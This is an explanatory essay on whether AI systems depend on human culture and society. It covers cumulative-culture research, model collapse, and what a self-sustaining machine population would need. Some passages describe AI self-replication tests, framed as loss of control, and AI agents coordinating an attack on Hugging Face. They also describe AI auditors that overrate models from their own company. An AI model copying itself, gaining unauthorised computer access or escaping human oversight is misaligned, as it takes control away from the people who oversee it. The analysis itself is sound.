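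They also argue from history that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, and write that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

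They also see a society inside individual AI models. In an earlier study of models that reason before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, two of them and their colleagues found that the reasoning resembled a conversation among people with different points of view who question and correct one another. Encouraging this conversational style improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded models only for right answers also made their reasoning more conversational.

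The opposing view is that one model with enough computing power would need no society. People had to form groups because a brain can't grow much larger, think much faster or absorb a colleague's memories. The advantages listed in *From AGI to ASI* weaken those limits, so history may be a poor guide to machines. The scribe's accounts also went beyond his understanding partly because he was one person with one lifetime. In principle, a single fast computer could do everything a group of programs does by running them in turn, and any useful debate could take place inside one model. Tran and Kiela's results on single questions give this view some support.

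The findings about conversational reasoning fit both views equally well. A model that argues with itself has one memory and one set of weights, and its "members" have no private information or interests of their own. If that counts as a society, then one giant machine could be a society too, and Evans and his co-authors would no longer disagree with the people they criticise. *From AGI to ASI* avoids the problem by allowing a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies.

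The dispute is more substantial if a society means separate agents that know different things, want different things or make different mistakes. Some separation seems likely to last, because information starts out in different places and companies won't give all their secrets to one machine. It is less clear whether many copies of one model would gain much from being a group. *From AGI to ASI* leaves this open. It notes that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. Evans and his co-authors mention MoltBook as an early glimpse of what they expect, but in the Superminds Test its members rarely answered one another.

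Machines could form societies of their own, without people. Evans and his co-authors write that "humans remain in the loop", working alongside AI agents in shared institutions. The history of human groups doesn't establish this, so their claim is better read as a proposal about how to design institutions.

As part of that proposal, they want AI systems to check one another, much as branches of government do. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination. Such checks need auditors that make different mistakes from the systems they audit. When Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others, the graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A government auditor built on the same model as the hiring program might approve its errors for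 the same reason.

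## What people and AI systems owe to accumulated culture

Engineers who design a bridge use arithmetic, steel and building codes that they inherited, mostly from people who are now dead. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Some writers reason that if most human intelligence belongs to civilisation, no single person or machine could get far ahead of civilisation.

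### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning toolkit Keras, made this case in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which argued against the idea of an explosion in which AI systems design ever better successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an explosion, not that one would happen.

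Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He thinks human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, and doubts that a newborn human brain would survive long in an octopus's body.

Yudkowsky answered that the theorem covers every conceivable world, including worlds without any patterns, while ours is full of them. He compared several ways of predicting a coin. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads next at

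(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. But if the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, the rule detects only a coin that lands heads about a third of the time, whereas a person notices the pattern. Each predictor copes with more of the situations that our world produces than the last, and that is all that "general" has to mean. People have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do.

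Chollet next argues that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. A gifted person 10,000 years ago grew up without writing, speaking a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities.

Yudkowsky replied that differences between people are weak evidence of what a different kind of mind could do, because all human brains have much the same design and size. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that rockets are impossible. He compared the isolated children's development to that of the part of the brain that handles vision, which also develops badly without light, though nobody concludes that light contains the knowledge of how to see. Light and other people were always present as the brain evolved,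 so it could come to need both to develop properly.

Chollet's central premise is that most human intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He infers that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that such an AI will be no more able than an individual human to build something greater than itself.

Yudkowsky objected that a task that needs millions of human brains may not need millions of brains of another kind. He cited Go, which human players had studied for many generations. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself and surpassed all human players within three days. He also cited Kasparov's chess win against the World team as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently.

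AlphaGo Zero is a counter-example to the claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned about a subject. But Go is unusually well suited to a machine that learns alone. The rules are complete, every game has a definite winner, and practice requires only computing time, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in those three days. Drug trials cannot be run at anything like that rate. Kasparov is a worse example for Yudkowsky's purpose, since he had studied the recorded games of earlier masters and owed as much to chess culture as his opponents did.

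Chollet's last premise is that self-improving systems already surround us and don't improve explosively. Science improves the tools of science, yet he thinks its progress has been roughly linear, because bottlenecks appear and researchers need ever longer training. Yudkowsky points to the world economy as a counterexample, since it has grown exponentially. He blames the slow pace of science on bureaucracy and on the need to teach every newborn from scratch, since nobody can copy knowledge between brains. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their experiments, progress might be 50 times faster.

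The growth of the world economy disproves the claim that such systems can improve only linearly. But it fits the rest of Chollet's picture quite well, because that growth came from billions of people, without any single mind outpacing the others. Yudkowsky's figure of 50 is a guess. The true figure would depend on how much of the research consists of experiments that thinking can't speed up, just as the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits the gain from adding workers.

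Chollet's central premise is that people depend on civilisation. Yudkowsky is more convincing about what follows from it, because the premise doesn't show that machines must depend on civilisation to the same degree. He hardly disputed the premise itself, which anthropologists have tried to test.

### Tasmania and the collective brain

According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the unit of adaptive human intelligence is a "collective brain" rather than the individual mind. If he is right, large, well-connected populations should have more complex technology than small, isolated ones, even when the people in both are equally clever.

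Henrich's 2004 model of this effect imagines a skill such as making fishing nets. In each generation, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most do worse, but a few do better, and a larger population will contain more of these few. The average skill, z, changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how much skill learners typically lose in copying, β measures how widely their results vary, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. A skill holds steady when the gains and losses balance, which happens at a population of

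N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is 8 times β for one skill and 9 times β for a harder one, the first skill needs about 1,670 people to sustain it and the second about 4,550. A society of 4,000 would keep the first and slowly lose the second.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century, according to Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012). In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich argued that Tasmanians had lost a series of valuable technologies over some 8,000 years, probably including bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

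His critics dispute both the history and the model. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) says that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make, since this only took breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Tasmanians who no longer made them still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which take more skill. The critics also argue that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents. If they learned only from their parents, population size would make no difference in the model.

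Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn first from their parents and then from anyone who does noticeably better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this mixture, which slows the gains and losses but leaves the break-even population unchanged. They postponed their answer on Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on that case. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it leaves the theory's most famous example in doubt.

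### Islands, surveys and experiments

The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd tested the idea in the Pacific, where the sea makes it easier to tell one population from another. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), they compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and the working parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

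Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, while Malekula, with about 1,100, had 13. A population 250 times larger had about five and a half times as many kinds. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but fewer kinds of tool (19) than Tikopia (22), which had 1,500 people. Ten societies are also a small sample, and Hawaii is so much larger than the others that it strongly influences the result.

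Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies from elsewhere that had compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex tools. Kline and Boyd's study supported the hypothesis, as did a study of small farming and herding societies by Mark Collard, one of the critics, and his colleagues. The other six found no effect of population. In four of those, only environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source would fail, was associated with more complex tools. People apparently made more elaborate equipment where a failed hunt could mean starvation.

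Henrich and colleagues objected that the negative studies used census populations, whereas the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. A band of 50 hunters who regularly meet other bands may belong to a network of thousands. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure contact between groups separately. The supportive studies also have a weakness. Larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice, and neither study separated this advantage from the one in Henrich's model. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size mattered much less under Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which concerns how far the parts of a thing depend on one another.

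In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 people into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game in which they made arrowheads, a simple task, and fishing nets, a harder one. The players first saw how to make both, and could then look at other members' work as they kept trying. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, the result is about how groups maintain a complex technology, not how they make it more complex.

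*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports another experiment, in which people made paper planes over several "generations". Planes flew further over time when each newcomer could study one earlier maker's work, but not when newcomers could study the work of two or four. People with more examples had better planes to copy but didn't benefit, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of them all. Those who learned from one earlier maker improved only about as much as people who practised alone.

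The link between population and technology is therefore uncertain, especially among hunter-gatherers. But Chollet's premise doesn't depend on that link. Even his supporters' strongest critics would agree that a Tasmanian child learned to build canoes from other people. The anthropologists disagree about how many people it takes to preserve such knowledge.

Henrich's equation also suggests why machines might differ from human societies. Societies need many people to maintain a skill because some of it is lost in copying. A computer can copy a file exactly, so one machine could preserve what might take a human society thousands of people. But exact copying also removes the lucky variations that produce improvements. When α and β are both zero, Δz is zero, so the skill neither decays nor advances. Machines that copied one another perfectly would therefore need another source of new knowledge.

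### Large models as cultural technologies

Most of the information in AI models currently comes from people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with minds. Such technologies let people use information that others have gathered. Farrell and colleagues write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in an indirect relationship with thousands of earlier applicants.

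Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four co-authors, make the point more sharply in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. A category error treats something as a kind of thing it is not, as someone would by attributing desires to a library.

Farrell and his co-authors argue from the contrast between people and other animals, which perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals, and large models, which learn statistical patterns from what people have written, drawn and filmed. The authors attribute the models' confident false statements to their having no conception of truth. They also list the living people involved, including tens of thousands of workers who rate the models' answers and the users who have to know what to ask. Culture needs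 innovators as well as imitators, and they think the models only imitate.

They accept that an artificial system could in principle do what human brains do. But in March 2025 they thought that all artificial systems were very far from doing so, and that giving large models more data and computing power wouldn't turn them into agents.

This is a good account of where the models' abilities came from. The charge of a category error is harder to defend, because something can be both a social technology and an agent. A company is a social technology, and on List and Pettit's account it is also an agent, with commitments that its members may not share. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that had learned from human text, but they coordinated the attack, which no library catalogue could do. James Evans, another of the four, later co-wrote the paper that predicts trillions of AI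 agents will join human society.

The thesis should affect what we expect to see. A library can't test a guess or learn from a failed experiment, so it would count against the thesis if models improved mainly through their own trials, or if they made discoveries that nobody had written down and that others could confirm. It would also count against the thesis if a system kept to a goal of its own for months and found ways around obstacles that its makers hadn't foreseen. If defenders of the thesis could describe all of these as rearrangements of human culture, it would no longer predict anything.

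### What happens when models learn from models

If models only reorganise what people have written, they should need a steady supply of new human writing, which may run short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developers will use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Models may also discourage people from writing more public text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar economic conflict between writers and distributors, who need each other even though distributors profit when they get the writing cheaply.

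As the web fills with AI-written text, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Researchers call the damage this can do "model collapse." In a simple case, a researcher fits a normal curve, the usual bell shape, to 100 people's heights. The researcher then discards the real heights, draws 100 new ones from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process.

Each curve is on average slightly too narrow. It centres on the average of its own 100 numbers, which lies closer to those numbers than the true average does. As a result, the expected variance, which measures the spread, shrinks by 1% a round. After 100 rounds the share left is

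0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. A few lucky runs raise that average, and in a typical run only about 13% would remain. Statisticians can correct the 1% bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they calculate the variance. Even then a typical run would lose nearly two-thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, because random changes compound: a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99%.

Now suppose that each round adds its 100 new heights to all the earlier ones, including the real ones, before fitting the next curve. The expected loss is 1% in the first round, a quarter of that in the second and a ninth in the third. The losses shrink so quickly that their total never reaches 2%.

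| Rounds | Variance left, using only the newest 100 heights | Variance left, keeping all earlier heights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Large samples also slow the narrowing. With a million heights per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the variance. But rare things can still be lost, even from a huge sample. If a fact appears once in a collection of a million sentences, and a million sentences are drawn from it at random with replacement, there is about a 37% chance that the new collection will leave the fact out and that later rounds will be unable to recover it.

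In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round, the models became only slightly worse, though most news reports presented the collapse as a threat to AI in general.

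Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) examined keeping the old data as a remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In a simple statistical model, error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's data replaced the old data. When the new data was added to the old instead, error never exceeded about 1.64 times its first-round level. They found the same contrast in models that generate text, molecules and images.

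By 2025 researchers were arguing partly about what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) found eight definitions in use and argued that the most alarming predictions assume conditions that developers don't work under, such as throwing away all their real data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) found that, in the cases it analysed, even a small share of synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its training set grew. These findings are compatible, since a model can avoid getting steadily worse and still gain little from more text generated by earlier models.

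Developers also select their synthetic data instead of using everything a model produces. About 40% of the training text for Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in 2024, was synthetic. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 did better on science and mathematics questions than the larger model that had produced much of this text. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on what AI systems generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

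Keeping the old data protects what models have already learned but adds nothing new. A model trained only on text from before 2020 and its own output could remain fluent and never learn about a law passed in 2026. New information has to come from another source, though that source doesn't always have to be human writing.

### Learning from results

Checking whether a model's answers work can produce new information for it to learn from. Suppose a model writes a thousand programs and 30 of them pass their tests. The model couldn't reliably tell beforehand which 30 would pass, so training on them teaches it something that training on its unchecked output would not.

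AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with the winner of each game as the check. Developers now use the method, called reinforcement learning, to train language models on tasks with checkable answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this stage of training had raised one model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. During this stage, the company rewarded the model for correct answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Later that year, *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao and colleagues, went further by having a model set its own programming puzzles and a computer check the solutions.

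Both systems had first learned from an enormous amount of human text. Yue and colleagues (2025) also questioned how much further training adds. Given many attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions with further training. The training seemed mainly to help the models find on the first attempt answers they could already find with more attempts. This is consistent with the cultural-technology thesis, at least for the models they tested.

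Discoveries would be stronger evidence against the thesis, but only if they are correct and new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that these ten were "open" only in the sense that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature well and found solutions that people had already published.

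The claims of 2026 are more ambitious. *From AGI to ASI* lists several as examples of what expensive AI runs can produce, but they differ greatly in how well anybody can check them:

| Claimed result | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Faster ways to multiply grids of numbers (2025) | Anyone can multiply out the formulas. Other mathematicians have confirmed the best-known one. |
| A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be much faster | A formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. |
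| Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from one OpenAI model | Many have Lean proofs, which others can run for themselves. The rest need expert review. |
| A proof that equations for the flow of a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time | OpenAI's own claim. |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard some logical puzzles are | Candidates only. |

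The third row refers to 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026).

The multiplication result, from 2025, is thus the only one in the table with clear independent confirmation. One of its methods multiplies two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 needed 49. The Lean proofs are the next strongest evidence because a computer can check them without anyone having to trust the AI or the company, though this check can't show that a theorem is new or worth having. The fluid-flow proof and the refutations would be far more important if they are right, but they are weaker evidence until specialists have checked them.

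Even one confirmed discovery shows that AI systems can produce knowledge that no person had, which counts against the view that they only pass on what people know. It counts less clearly against the comparison with markets, because prices also reflect more than any one trader knows. People chose the problems, and the systems relied on mathematics that people had built up over centuries, but human mathematicians rely on it too, and we still credit them with their theorems.

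Mathematics and programming are also the fields where answers are easiest to check. Finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to patients and waiting. An AI system might learn from such trials without reading any human commentary, but it would need laboratories, instruments and access to patients.

### Having learned from people and still needing them

AI models got nearly all their early knowledge from people, as people get nearly all of theirs from other people. Chollet's argument and the cultural-technology thesis both start from this claim, which is sound, but it doesn't imply that models need those people to keep writing.

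If everybody stopped writing tomorrow, machines could still read and copy the books, articles and programs already stored on disks. People depend on a living culture in large part because one brain can't hold a library, and what it knows is lost when it dies. A machine could store the whole written record, and its successors could start from there. It would still need to learn about anything that changed after the record ended. Telescopes, sensors and automated tests could supply some of that information, but people or machines would have to build and maintain them.

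People are harder to replace as a source of facts about themselves. Only they can show which songs they now like, what they would pay for a house or whether they think a new law is fair. The workers who rate chatbots' answers provide this kind of information, and a model that imitated their ratings would gradually fall behind as tastes changed. An AI system would therefore need to keep learning from people for as long as it served them. If it stopped serving them, it would lose much of its reason to know what they wanted.

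The written record also leaves out skills that people have never managed to put into words, including some that keep factories running. A machine could try to learn these skills by watching or questioning the people who have them. If those people died first, it would have to rediscover the skills by trial and error, and nobody knows how long that would take.

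## What a self-sustaining machine population would need

If people disappeared, machines would have to replace much more than unwritten skills. They would need electricity, spare parts and new computers, and the means to make all of these. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, used this idea to define "self-sufficient AI" as a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AI systems must be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

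Cotra proposed this as an alternative to arguing about whether AGI has arrived. She finds that people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently but can easily picture a world with no living people.

Machines would need constant maintenance just to stay switched on. Robots would have to look after the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. Repairs can't keep a machine running forever, so the robots would eventually have to replace everything, including the chips and themselves.

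AI systems might find it easy at first to make more copies of themselves. They could make their code more efficient, or train smaller versions of themselves, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects these gains to run out, after which more copies would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build new data centres and power stations.

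If the population kept growing, it would use up its easiest sources of power and raw materials and have to find others. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would require new science. Eventually the hardware might resemble bacteria, copying itself within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

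Her definition includes growth, but a machine population would not have to grow to do without people. If it replaced every part that wore out and stayed the same size for a thousand years, its upkeep would be independent of them. The important layers for deciding whether AI needs people are therefore repair and replacement.

### Ability and deployment

An AI system could have all the necessary skills and still fail Cotra's test. Suppose it could run every power station with robots, but people had kept that work for themselves. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the system could build the robots it needed.

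Cotra regards this as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper. Anyone who thinks they would wait disagrees with her about what will happen, not about the definition. But she also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. A few people will still do odd jobs among many robots, and it won't be clear how replaceable they are, since nobody can remove them all to find out.

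Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a similar definition of AGI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he means an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if it were put into a robot body and all humans suddenly vanished. He admitted that this would be very hard to measure. Coinlive reports that he thought it captured the difference between a tool that constantly relies on human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

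Buterin's definition assumes the AI has a robot body, so meeting it depends only on the AI's ability. A sufficiently capable AI confined to a data centre could meet his definition but not Cotra's. His standard is also much higher than the usual meaning of AGI, since no single person could keep a civilisation going.

### Copying a program and building a computer

Copying the file that holds an AI model takes few resources, but each running copy needs chips. If the world had a million suitable chips and each copy needed eight, 125,000 copies could run at once, however many files existed. Better software might cut the requirement to four chips per copy and double the number running. To run more than that, people or machines would have to make more chips.

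Tests of "self-replication" in today's AI are about copying software. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its tasks as a simplified version of an AI copying itself across computers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. However, the institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence that models had tried to copy themselves spontaneously.

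Later models may do better, but even complete success at these tasks wouldn't make AI self-sufficient. A program that spread across other people's servers would depend on the staff who run them, much as a virus depends on the cells it infects. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the finding under loss of control, which fits it better than self-sufficiency. Copies on many computers would be harder to find and delete, but they would all still need electricity to run.

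### A machine that builds itself

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design early computers, was the first to work seriously on whether a machine could build a copy of itself. Sceptics had two main objections. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line does when it makes cars. The other was that a machine would need a complete description of itself. Since the description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

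Von Neumann imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain how it would work:

1. The robot picks up a part and checks whether it is the one the tape calls for. If it isn't, the robot throws it back and tries another.
2. It joins the right parts together until it has built a second robot, whose tape is blank.
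3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one.
4. It switches the second robot on.

The robot avoids the endless series of descriptions by using the tape in two ways. It first follows the tape as instructions, then copies it without following it, so the tape only has to describe the robot and not itself. Living cells do something similar when they use their DNA as instructions for making proteins and separately copy it for their offspring.

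The robot was only an informal sketch, so von Neumann also worked out a mathematical version on an imaginary grid. Each square in the grid is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern of squares that could extend an arm into an empty region and build any inactive pattern there, including a copy of itself, which it could then switch on. A machine can therefore, in principle, make another as complex as itself.

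Neither version has to make its own parts. The robot finds them in the sea, and the grid supplies as many squares as the pattern needs. Self-copying is less impressive the more the surroundings provide. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plant, announced in 1980, where industrial robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. The plant would save a lot of labour, but it would still rely on others to mine iron ore and generate electricity.

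### The lunar factory and closure

In the summer of 1980, a team in a NASA-sponsored study asked what a self-copying machine would need if nobody supplied the parts. They designed a factory for the Moon that would start as a "seed" of 100 tonnes. Robots would strip-mine the soil and melt some of it into paving slabs for a foundation. Other equipment would extract chemical elements, make parts and assemble them into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for a complete copy. If every copy did the same, after ten working years there would be 512 factories.

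Freitas and Gilbreath, who edited the study, stress that the design was a proof of principle and its figures were only crude estimates. The team's most useful idea for thinking about AI is closure, the extent to which a self-copying system can supply its own needs. The team divided it into closure of matter, energy and information, which means the factory has to make all its parts, generate enough power in the right form, and direct the work.

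A system with closure can still take in matter and energy from outside. The lunar factory would use sunlight and soil, as a plant does, but it would collect them itself. It could also have closure of matter without closure of information. The team thought that people on Earth might operate the factory by remote control, so it could reproduce physically but still depend on them for decisions. Advanced AI might take over those decisions. The team estimated that the factory would need 272 billion bits of computer memory, or 34 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold. Working out instructions that covered every fault and surprise would probably be harder than storing them.

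Closure of matter is difficult because each missing part may lead to others. If a factory can't make its own ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that makes them, but that machine may contain a grinding wheel the factory can't make either. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds. When r is less than 1, the total number is

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

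The designers end up with 2,000 kinds of part if r is 0.5, and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r stays at 1 or more, the list of parts never ends and the factory can't achieve closure.

Freitas and Gilbreath argue that the list must end, because the world's industry contains a finite set of machines that can make all the others. This is good evidence that closure is possible for an industry with people in it, the kind they were describing, but it doesn't show how far machines could manage alone. They also concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

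A factory also needs enough of the right chemical elements. The team calculated how much lunar soil it would have to process for each kilogram of product if it imported nothing. The answer depended heavily on what the factory consisted of:

| Material the factory is made of | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of product |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own design for the factory | 18 | 45 kg |
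| A mixture based on American consumption of non-fuel materials in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| A mixture based on American consumption in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply more than 90% of the mass. Nearly all the extra digging would be for small amounts of rare elements, so the team suggested it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of each factory on the Moon and send the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", because a system needs them only in small amounts but can't do without them.

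### Running out of imports

A small import requirement still limits growth if the imports stop. Suppose that 1% of the mass of each new factory has to come from Earth, and that the factories have 10 tonnes of imports in store when deliveries end. The most they can then build is

10 tonnes / 0.01 = 1,000 tonnes

or ten more factories of 100 tonnes each. If the number of factories doubles every year, one factory will build one copy in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. It and its copies will then have used seven tonnes of imports, and the rest will run out during the fourth year.

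Reducing the import requirement to 0.1% would let the factories build 100 copies, ten times as many. But they would use up the stock in the seventh year, only three years later, because a doubling population soon outgrows any fixed supply. Once growth stopped, the imported parts would keep wearing out. Recycling parts from scrapped machines might slow the decline, but the population would eventually shrink unless the factories could make the missing parts or do without them.

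These figures measure closure by mass, which can make a system look more independent than it is. In earlier studies of manufacturing in space, engineers thought 90–96% closure was attainable, but they expected to import items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Importing chips made sense for a lunar factory because they weigh very little. But AI runs on chips, so a machine industry that made 99% of its own mass but no chips would have buildings, vehicles and power stations, and would lose the AI that ran them as the existing chips failed.

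Speed also matters. The team distinguished between making every kind of part, making enough of each, and making them fast enough. A plant that can make every type of chip still won't sustain an AI population if it makes 100 chips a year and 1,000 fail each year.

### How long a robot has to last

The same problem applies to the robots that do the work. A simple condition, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies, relates their durability to their workload. Suppose each robot lasts *L* years and spends a share *m* of its working time maintaining everything else, such as mines, power stations and chip plants. Suppose also that a new robot costs *a* robot-years of work, including the work of obtaining its materials and parts. Over its life, each robot has *L*(1 − *m*) years left for making new ones. The population grows only if

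*L*(1 − *m*) > *a*

If *a* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.3, a robot that lasts five years has 3.5 years for making others, enough to make seven. A robot that lasts six months has only 0.35 years, enough to make 0.7 of a replacement. A thousand such robots would build 700 replacements, which would build 490, and so on until none remained. The population breaks even when robots last 0.5/0.7 years, or about eight and a half months.

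Even durable robots can die out if other work leaves them too little time to build replacements. A robot that lasts five years and spends 95% of its time on maintenance has only three months left for building others, half the time it takes to build one.

Cotra and Lee discuss how long robots would last in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. If a new motor would fix the robot, its life isn't over, and the work of fitting the motor counts towards *m*. If the robot were beyond repair after a week, the population could survive only if building a replacement took less than about five days of robot work, with *m* still at 0.3. The more work a machine takes to build, the longer it has to last,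 so short-lived machines could sustain themselves, as bacteria do, if they took little work to build.

The condition assumes that every robot can do every job, that materials and energy never run short, and that breakdowns happen at a steady rate, but a storm might destroy thousands of machines at once. It leaves out the time it takes to build a mine or a factory. It also treats *a* as fixed, although robots might learn to make one another with less work.

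It also assumes that maintenance takes the same share of the robots' time in a small population as in a large one. But a population can't operate half a power station or a tenth of a chip plant. Suppose that keeping the essential industries running takes 300,000 robots, whatever the size of the population. A million robots that each last five years would spend 30% of their time on this work and multiply. If there were only 320,000, they would spend about 94% of their time on it and die out. A machine population might therefore need to reach a minimum size before it could support itself, even if its robots were very good.

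Cotra and Lee also consider weaker milestones, in which some people remain. Cotra asks how many people a population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could follow instructions through an earpiece. Lee thinks the systems would need a great many people, because the work is spread over so many places. If a mine in Chile has one task that robots can't do, someone has to be there to do it.

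### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

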